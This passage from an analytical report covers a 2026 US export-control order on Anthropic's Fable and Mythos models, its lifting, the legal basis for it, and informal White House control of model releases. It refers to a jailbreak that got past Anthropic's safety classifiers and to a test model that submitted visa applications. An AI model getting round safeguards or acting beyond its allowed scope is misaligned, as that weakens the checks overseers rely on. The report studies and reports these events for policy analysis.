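Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but denied that it gave attackers anything new. On 12 June the company said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. On 30 June it reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic said the technique had only unlocked requests that were probably harmless and that the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

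Moussouris supported Anthropic on the main point, telling Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Her view carries weight because she had read the report, although at Anthropic's invitation. She said that some of the flaws had been planted for the test, which differs slightly from the company's first statement that they were "previously known".

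This evidence shows that the demonstration gave an attacker little or no additional help, but not what the same technique could have done against harder targets, which the government could reasonably worry about. Mowshowitz proposed testing this by having someone use the bypass to attack real software through Fable, choosing software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models cannot. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

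Many security professionals also thought the order was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, which appeared on 14 June. Its signers argued that the Anthropic models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good. They asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. As people kept signing, the reported count rose from 54 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* to more than 100 in SC Media and nearly 150 by 16 June in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter is good evidence of what defenders stood to lose but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

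### Whether the earlier disputes played a part

Like Transformer, Dean Ball had doubts about the administration's motive, writing that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated.

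There is no direct evidence that the order was retaliation. The NSA's concerns about who had Mythos offer another explanation, and within two weeks the administration was also asking OpenAI to limit a release. But officials' comments show that they already distrusted Anthropic when they made the decision. One told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving the company a chance and now felt that "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough to settle the matter. Outsiders could not tell how much of the decision rested on technical risk, partly because the government had not published its reasons.

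### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. On Thursday four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had relied on, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

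Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes them as a small group of cybersecurity firms, but Semafor's account is more detailed and drew on the letter itself.

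Fable stayed restricted for everyone. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress in addressing the risks and had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios noted that it was unclear how the company had dealt with the jailbreak.

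On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models in a letter that Reuters also saw. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. Sobhan reports that the company also committed to look for and address security risks. Commerce could reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

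Anthropic announced a new classifier the same day and said that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests would go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The cost was that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic made four public commitments as well:

- It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help with the testing.
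- It would quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it built in response.
- It would set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but access to Mythos was more limited. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, and the Atlantic Council describes the model as confined to approved American organisations. The licence requirement had ended, but the government apparently still helped decide who could use Mythos.

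Press accounts of the shutdown's length vary from two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) to about three weeks (Sobhan). Commerce exempted the trusted partners 14 days after 12 June and lifted the controls after 18 days. Fable came back after 19 days.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing on 14 July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. Officials from the White House and the Treasury had joined the calls with Amodei, but no department other than Commerce had to examine the evidence formally before Lutnick sent the letter.

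Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic did not say when those tests took place, so CAISI may have reached that view only after the order. If CAISI held that view earlier, the government's own testers had a much better opinion of Fable's safeguards than the order implied.

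Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, although he expected further rules on model releases. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he called the restrictions a step towards objective standards across the government. Another member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not come forward.

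## Whether existing law allows such an order

Export control law gives the US government firm authority over the weights of a frontier model, but much weaker authority over people who use a model that stays on the developer's computers. The June order relied mainly on the weaker authority. It probably exceeded the Commerce Department's powers, at least as applied to ordinary users, but Commerce lifted it before any court could rule on it.

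### The three conditions for a licence

An American company needs an export licence only if the law covers what it supplies, supplying it counts as an export, and a rule or notice requires a licence for that export.

The Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code (2021), defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. An export is either sending an item out of the United States, in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are not foreign persons, so the June order did not apply to permanent residents. Similar definitions cover moving an item from one foreign country to another and passing it to a new user within the same foreign country.

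BIS usually requires licences through a public list of items or through published rules about dangerous buyers and uses. An is-informed letter lets BIS skip the public comment that a new rule normally involves, but it can satisfy only the third condition. If a company is not exporting anything, telling it that its exports need a licence has no legal effect.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms that it was an is-informed letter. Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which deals with emerging technology, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which deals with foreign military intelligence.

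### Whether a model is "technology"

The Act defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Model weights fit this definition fairly well, since nobody can run a model without them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them the cleanest fit for export controls.

Lutnick's letter, however, named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The law firm also notes that technology must be necessary for some other item, and that Lutnick did not identify one. The regulations do list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but that word has been there since at least 1996, before frontier models existed.

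Commerce could instead classify a model as software. That would make it an item, so sending a copy abroad would be an export. Within the United States, however, only the release of source code counts as an export. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and a model's weights look more like object code than source code.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exclusion for widely disseminated software. This argument seems weak for Fable. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the exclusion requires public availability without restrictions on further dissemination. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable but could not copy it. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better, which the AI Diffusion Rule expressly exempted, according to Jenner & Block's *What's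 Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

A court would therefore probably accept that Commerce can control the weights of a closed model, but Commerce would have more difficulty with the second condition.

### Whether remote access is an export

When someone in Paris sends Fable a prompt, they receive an answer but not the model's weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending laws on technology transfers to cover the mere use of technology.

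BIS had long taken the opposite position. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, as saying that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the firm wrote on 30 June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it, because the technology has not been revealed. Fable users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

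Commerce's best reply is that it could argue access amounts to a release because users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone object code as a release. Distillation is in any case a reason to control mass querying, since a customer who asks Fable to fix a spreadsheet is not extracting the model. The dispute in June was also about hacking rather than distillation.

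The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would settle the matter by amending the export control statute to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has, and passage by the House alone does not change the law.

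Some doubted that Lutnick's letter covered remote access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. But Commerce evidently thought it did. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which spoke of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. They would not have needed permission if access had been unrestricted. Lutnick's interpretation of his letter cannot broaden what the statute allows, but it made ignoring the letter very risky for Anthropic.

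### Whether the answers are exports

Commerce could avoid most of this difficulty by controlling a model's answers instead of access to the model. An answer plainly travels to the user. As Rozenshtein points out, the answer may itself be technology if it contains the information needed to build a controlled item.

Just Security's article on outputs argues that existing law clearly covers such answers, because the definitions depend on the information itself, not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the State Department's separate rules for military technology to put straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so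 the test does not show how useful they would be to a weapons programme.

On this theory, the developer is the exporter because it decides who can use the model and which safeguards to apply. It could owe civil penalties even if a user bypassed those safeguards with a jailbreak.

But the theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He did not specify any kind of answer or say which controlled items the answers might help someone build. The theory would not cover most of what Fable produced, such as essays and ordinary code. To justify blocking everything, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

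A developer would also struggle to comply with a rule that applied to a model's answers. Deciding whether a piece of technical information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it and where. The same information might go freely to a Canadian in Canada, need a licence for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia.

### Whether the two grounds support a worldwide rule

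Even if access to Fable was an export, Commerce still needed a legal basis for requiring a licence, and neither ground it cited clearly supports a rule covering every foreign person.

Section 4817(b)(1) authorises interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", but only for technology that the government has identified through an interagency process. In that process, officials must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would work. The process must also include a period for public comment. When setting the level of control, Commerce must take into account which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology.

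Kessler testified that the order needed no interagency review, S&P Global reported. That may be right for is-informed letters generally, but section 4817 contains its own interagency requirement. In their 18 June letter to Lutnick, posted on Rep. Liccardo's website, the four House members asked whether Commerce had complied with it. The government could argue that it needs interim controls because a full process takes too long. But the text only lets Commerce skip publishing a new regulation, not identifying the technology.

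Section 744.22(b) requires less procedure. It lets BIS demand a licence for specific exports of any covered item when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will obtain it. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk, but says using this ground against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, is unprecedented. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, was among those who lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

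The best defence of the worldwide rule is that Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were, so an order limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer, for example, could have opened an account while posing as a customer in Canada. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive on similar grounds, describing a sweeping suspension as the cautious way to stop an export while officials examine the technical evidence. This reasoning might justify a short order covering Fable, but it is much less convincing for Mythos, whose users Anthropic had vetted.

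The Act also states that officials should use export controls only as far as necessary, after fully considering the economic effects, and that controls are less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same thing. Anthropic's evidence that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws is directly relevant to that last point. But these provisions are statements of policy, and a challenger would probably find them hard to enforce in court.

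It is not clear that another statute would have served Commerce better. Harvard Law Review considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury uses to impose sanctions. The act covers some services, including certain cloud services already restricted under the sanctions on Russia. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, and the existing emergency order on communications technology applies to imports from foreign adversaries, not American exports.

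### Foreign staff inside the United States

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

This gives Commerce a good case for controlling which foreign employees can handle a model's weights. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might shut out some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the problem that worries the government, and that in the long run it would make foreign talent much harder to recruit. Universities and defence companies already manage the risk of giving foreign employees access to sensitive technology with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, security measures, training and audits. Just Security's article on outputs recommends the same for AI developers, with logs of how employees use internal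 models.

An employee who only types prompts into Fable, however, is legally doing what a customer does, so the arguments about remote access apply again. If prompting a model is not a release of its technology, Commerce had no authority under the deemed-export rule to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using Fable. If it is a release, the rule affects far more than AI companies. Greenberg Traurig points out that a business could then commit a deemed export when a foreign contractor uses a sales or programming tool that sends requests to the model in the background.

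### How far a court could look

People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or ignores the evidence. Congress exempted nearly all decisions under the export control statute from the Act's rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, so Anthropic could not have used the Act to argue that officials had overreacted to a minor jailbreak.

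A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. Courts make the first kind of claim hard to win when Congress has barred the usual way of challenging an order, and they are reluctant to question national security judgements. A judge might therefore agree to decide whether remote access is an export, which is a question about the meaning of a statute, but not whether Fable was dangerous.

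Anthropic could also have ignored the letter and defended itself later, though few companies would risk the penalties to test a legal theory. The statute guarantees a hearing on the record before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, but the penalty for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If every foreign customer counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for a thousand customers would be at least $300 million. The company's executives might also face criminal charges.

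### The Legion LegalTech case

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead, filing its complaint in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

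Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statute and disputed that using a model in the cloud amounts to a release of technology. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime. It described its losses as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in AI cannot regain lost ground. Anthropic was not a party to the case. When The Next Web asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it.

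Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. By then there was no order left to cancel. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a ruling, but Legion did not pursue the case that far, so the court never ruled on the government's reading of the law.

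The risk to customers remains. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, notes that in his letter of 30 June Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Legion had an obvious interest in the criticism, but this description of the letter is consistent with the press reports.

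### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. An order that takes a language model offline might be a prior restraint, but only if it stops something that counts as speech.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged, on free speech grounds, a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D* that a district court treated his source code as speech, while the appeals court distinguished it from object code, which gives instructions to a machine. The case ended without a binding precedent. Bernstein's argument would help a researcher who wants to publish an algorithm much more than a company that wants to keep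 selling access to a model.

Weights are harder to classify. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. But an essay in Lawfare argues that a language model is a model of expression and has a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Rozenshtein's view seems more convincing for the weights themselves, because people don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks.

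The case for First Amendment protection is stronger when it concerns what people do with a model. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Americans' established right to receive information from any source and companies' established right to make editorial choices, which the Supreme Court recently confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barthold compares a developer's choices about training data and guardrails to editing. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* objects that an answer from ChatGPT may express an opinion that neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI holds, so it is hard to regard as one person's communication to another. This objection weakens the editorial argument more than the argument based on the right to receive information.

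Even if a model's output is protected speech, the government can sometimes require permission first. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order classifying research, from an administrative one, such as a system for approving model releases. The government can defend a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, but it can defend an administrative restraint more easily if the procedure is fair. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, the government must decide within a brief, fixed time and bear the burden of proof, and a court must rule promptly. The June order would do badly under that standard because it had no end date and no route to a prompt ruling.

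The government would probably answer that it had targeted hacking ability, not ideas, and that its order left Americans free to use both models. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A court might accept this argument, although Lutnick's reported reply that taking the model down was "the point" would weaken it.

Congress has also written a free-speech limit into the export control statute. The statute twice incorporates sanctions law's bar on controlling "informational materials", once for export controls generally and once for the emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited. Harvard Law Review mistakenly says that export law lacks this limit. Legion invoked the limit in its complaint, but the argument is untested. It may be weaker than it looks, because the exception in the sanctions rules is for materials that already exist, while a model generates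 its answers on request.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that nobody yet knows whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible because a deadline and prompt access to a court burden the government much less than losing the whole system in litigation. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball asking who outside the developers could bring such a case. A customer like Legion, which has a contract and a measurable loss, plausibly could.

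### Whether Congress has spoken clearly enough

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Deciding who may use the most capable AI models would very likely qualify as such a power. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that a system for approving releases would need new legislation.

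Commerce can reply that Congress gave it broad and flexible powers over technology exports, including an express power to notify a single company. Courts have also usually allowed the executive more freedom in national security than in domestic regulation, though lawyers disagree about how strictly the doctrine applies to national security. This reply is fairly strong for an order that stops weights from going to China, but much weaker for one that takes a consumer product away from everyone, because Congress wrote the statute to govern exports.

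### What a lawful order could reach today

Neither BIS nor a court appears to have settled these questions since the order ended. The administration's voluntary framework might clarify how the administration understands its powers, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had still not published the framework. For now, whether an order is lawful depends largely on what it restricts.

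An order limited to weights would have the strongest legal basis, and it would not affect ordinary users. Commerce could require a licence before a developer sends a closed model's weights abroad or lets a foreign employee handle them. It could do this with another letter or, as Mayer Brown suggests, by adding weights to a holding category for items not yet on the main control list, so that every developer would know which models the government was worried about. It might also revive the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on weights, since the administration never finished withdrawing that rule.

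Commerce could also restrict particular answers if it named the controlled items those answers would help someone build. A developer could then design its filters around a definite list.

Another power in the statute does not depend on an export. Section 4813 requires Americans to get a licence for activities, including services, that may support the development or use of nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. Commerce can impose this requirement by notifying one company. If a customer were using a model to develop a biological weapon, officials could probably order the developer to stop serving that customer without proving that remote access is an export. Hacking is not on the list, but the statute separately requires the President to control Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services. That would give the government a reasonable basis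 for cutting off named intelligence services and the companies that act for them.

A worldwide ban on remote access is much harder to defend under current law. Export controls would also do little to restrict weights a developer has already published, and they give Commerce no direct power to stop an American in the United States from using a model. A developer with reliable nationality checks could therefore receive the same letter Anthropic did and still serve its American customers.

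## Restriction by request instead of by order

Officials who doubt that the law supports an order can ask the developer for the same result. A request needs no statute, and it can cover American users as well as foreign ones. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their models, and both companies complied. The requests caused less disruption than the June order, but outsiders had no way to check how officials had used their influence. By autumn, officials were openly warning that a company that refused to cooperate could face export controls.

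### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

In April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies and organisations access to its Mythos preview, which would have brought the total to around 120. An administration official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson (*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*) that the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan.

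Officials had two reasons for opposing wider access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The first was security, a reasonable concern because a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The second was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the new users without slowing the government's own use of the model. A law about dangerous models would probably not let officials restrict access for the second reason, but an informal request doesn't require anyone to separate it from the first.

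Anthropic complied. Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal authority in the matter, but thought it would have been unwise for the company to test this by going ahead. The administration reversed its refusal before the June order, approving a list of 111 further organisations. It is unclear why officials changed their minds.

### Executive Order 14409

The President's order of 2 June was meant to formalise such dealings. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, an earlier draft gave the government access to new models 90 days before launch. Officials argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory the programme should be, and the final order asks for up to 30 days of early access.

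The text appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order also calls for a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

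- ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who receive the model early.

Agencies share test results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know where the threshold is until officials say its model has crossed it.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The public launch comes later, with no fixed date, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than 30 days to launch publicly.

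The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Agencies therefore cannot use that section as their authority for licensing, but they keep their other legal powers, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic ten days later. A White House official told Axios that the order bars any such requirement, which goes further than the text. A developer could not enforce this provision in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

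### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the White House since before the order against Anthropic. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, according to a post by Altman quoted by the Center for American Progress.

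OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the participants' identities with the government. The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it sent officials names, that the government gave feedback, and that the government had approved the first customers. There were about 20 of these customers, and the announcement did not name them.

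No one had reported a jailbreak or an attack. In OpenAI's tests, the largest model, Sol, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The request was therefore a precaution against what the model might be able to do, which is a lower threshold for restricting access than the one officials said Anthropic had crossed.

The preview also covered two smaller models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already public, but reported strong gains on a hacking test for all three new models. It's unclear whether officials asked OpenAI to hold back the smaller models or OpenAI chose to release all three together.

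While CAISI tested the models, OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, but he did not specify the changes (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*), 13 days later than planned.

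Press reports said the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

### Who chooses the early users

The same disagreement arose again a week later. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were now deciding which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic had previously made those choices itself through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the government was exercising this control through a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve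 companies' releases.

Both accounts could be true, because CNBC's sources were talking about who gets a model early, while the official was talking about whether a company may release it. Under the June executive order, officials are openly expected to help choose early users. The important question is whether a developer can include a customer that officials dislike, and there is no public example of one succeeding.

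### An unpublished framework

On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits in late July. Three of the companies the framework was most likely to affect had therefore helped to edit rules that their customers could not read. An official said the administration was also consulting many other companies.

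The next day, five Democratic senators complained about this secrecy in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. They accepted that officials might have been responding to real dangers, but objected to opaque decisions made case by case. They asked what standards and legal authority officials relied on, which agencies decided, and what a company could do if it disagreed. In mid-October, Conner reported that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unclear which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

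### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies accepted four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a separate internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

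The accord does not restrict access to any model, but it could matter in a dispute about access because officials can accuse a company of breaking its promises. The Cato Institute points out that nobody has said which agency will judge whether companies keep their commitments, or what would count as a breach. Another Cato writer, Londono (2026), was more positive about this kind of arrangement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* called the voluntary commitment between the White House and leading developers a good step in many ways, since it points towards an industry that regulates itself.

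Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its first action came after one of Anthropic's test models submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of problems or inadequate efforts to fix them. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

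Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and is responsible for a system through which developers will report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The day after the meeting, an interviewer asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

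### What happens to a company that declines

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone. In its view, the administration now sets the standards a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public can use it. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one.

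Under a real licensing system, a company that releases a model without approval breaks the law. The best way to test the claim is therefore to see what happens when a developer refuses a government request.

Anthropic is the only developer known to have refused such a request. By Michael's account, the company refused to pull back Fable, a jailbroken model, and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic's side disputes parts of that account, but Amodei did decline to withdraw the model, and the order followed the same day. This example is limited because Fable was already on sale and someone had reported a specific flaw in it. No developer is known to have skipped the government's tests or launched a new model against officials' wishes, so the consequences of doing either are uncertain.

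OpenAI's cooperation is also ambiguous evidence. It was already working with the White House before 12 June, so fear of an order like Anthropic's cannot fully explain its cooperation. But the request to limit GPT-5.6 came soon after that order, and OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. A company may cooperate because it agrees, wants goodwill or is afraid, and outsiders cannot tell which.

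Michael's interview strengthened the case for calling the system a form of licensing, because he presented export controls as a tool for dealing with companies that do not cooperate. That is a much broader category than companies with dangerous models. Before the interview, the administration could have described the June order as an exceptional response to a particular jailbreak.

Requests still differ from licensing in important ways. If officials overlook a model or can't decide, the developer can release it, whereas under licensing it would stay off the market until they approved it. The threat behind a request is also weaker than it appears, because another worldwide order against remote access would have a weak legal basis. A company that resisted might win in court, but it would risk heavy penalties and could lose weeks of foreign revenue before a judge ruled.

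The publicly reported interventions also involve only two companies and models with unusual hacking ability. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in the summer of 2026 for developers with a Mythos-class model, but it is too strong for the industry as a whole. Officials appear to have an informal veto that they use when a release worries them, and there is little sign that developers of less capable models have to ask for approval.

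### The case for asking

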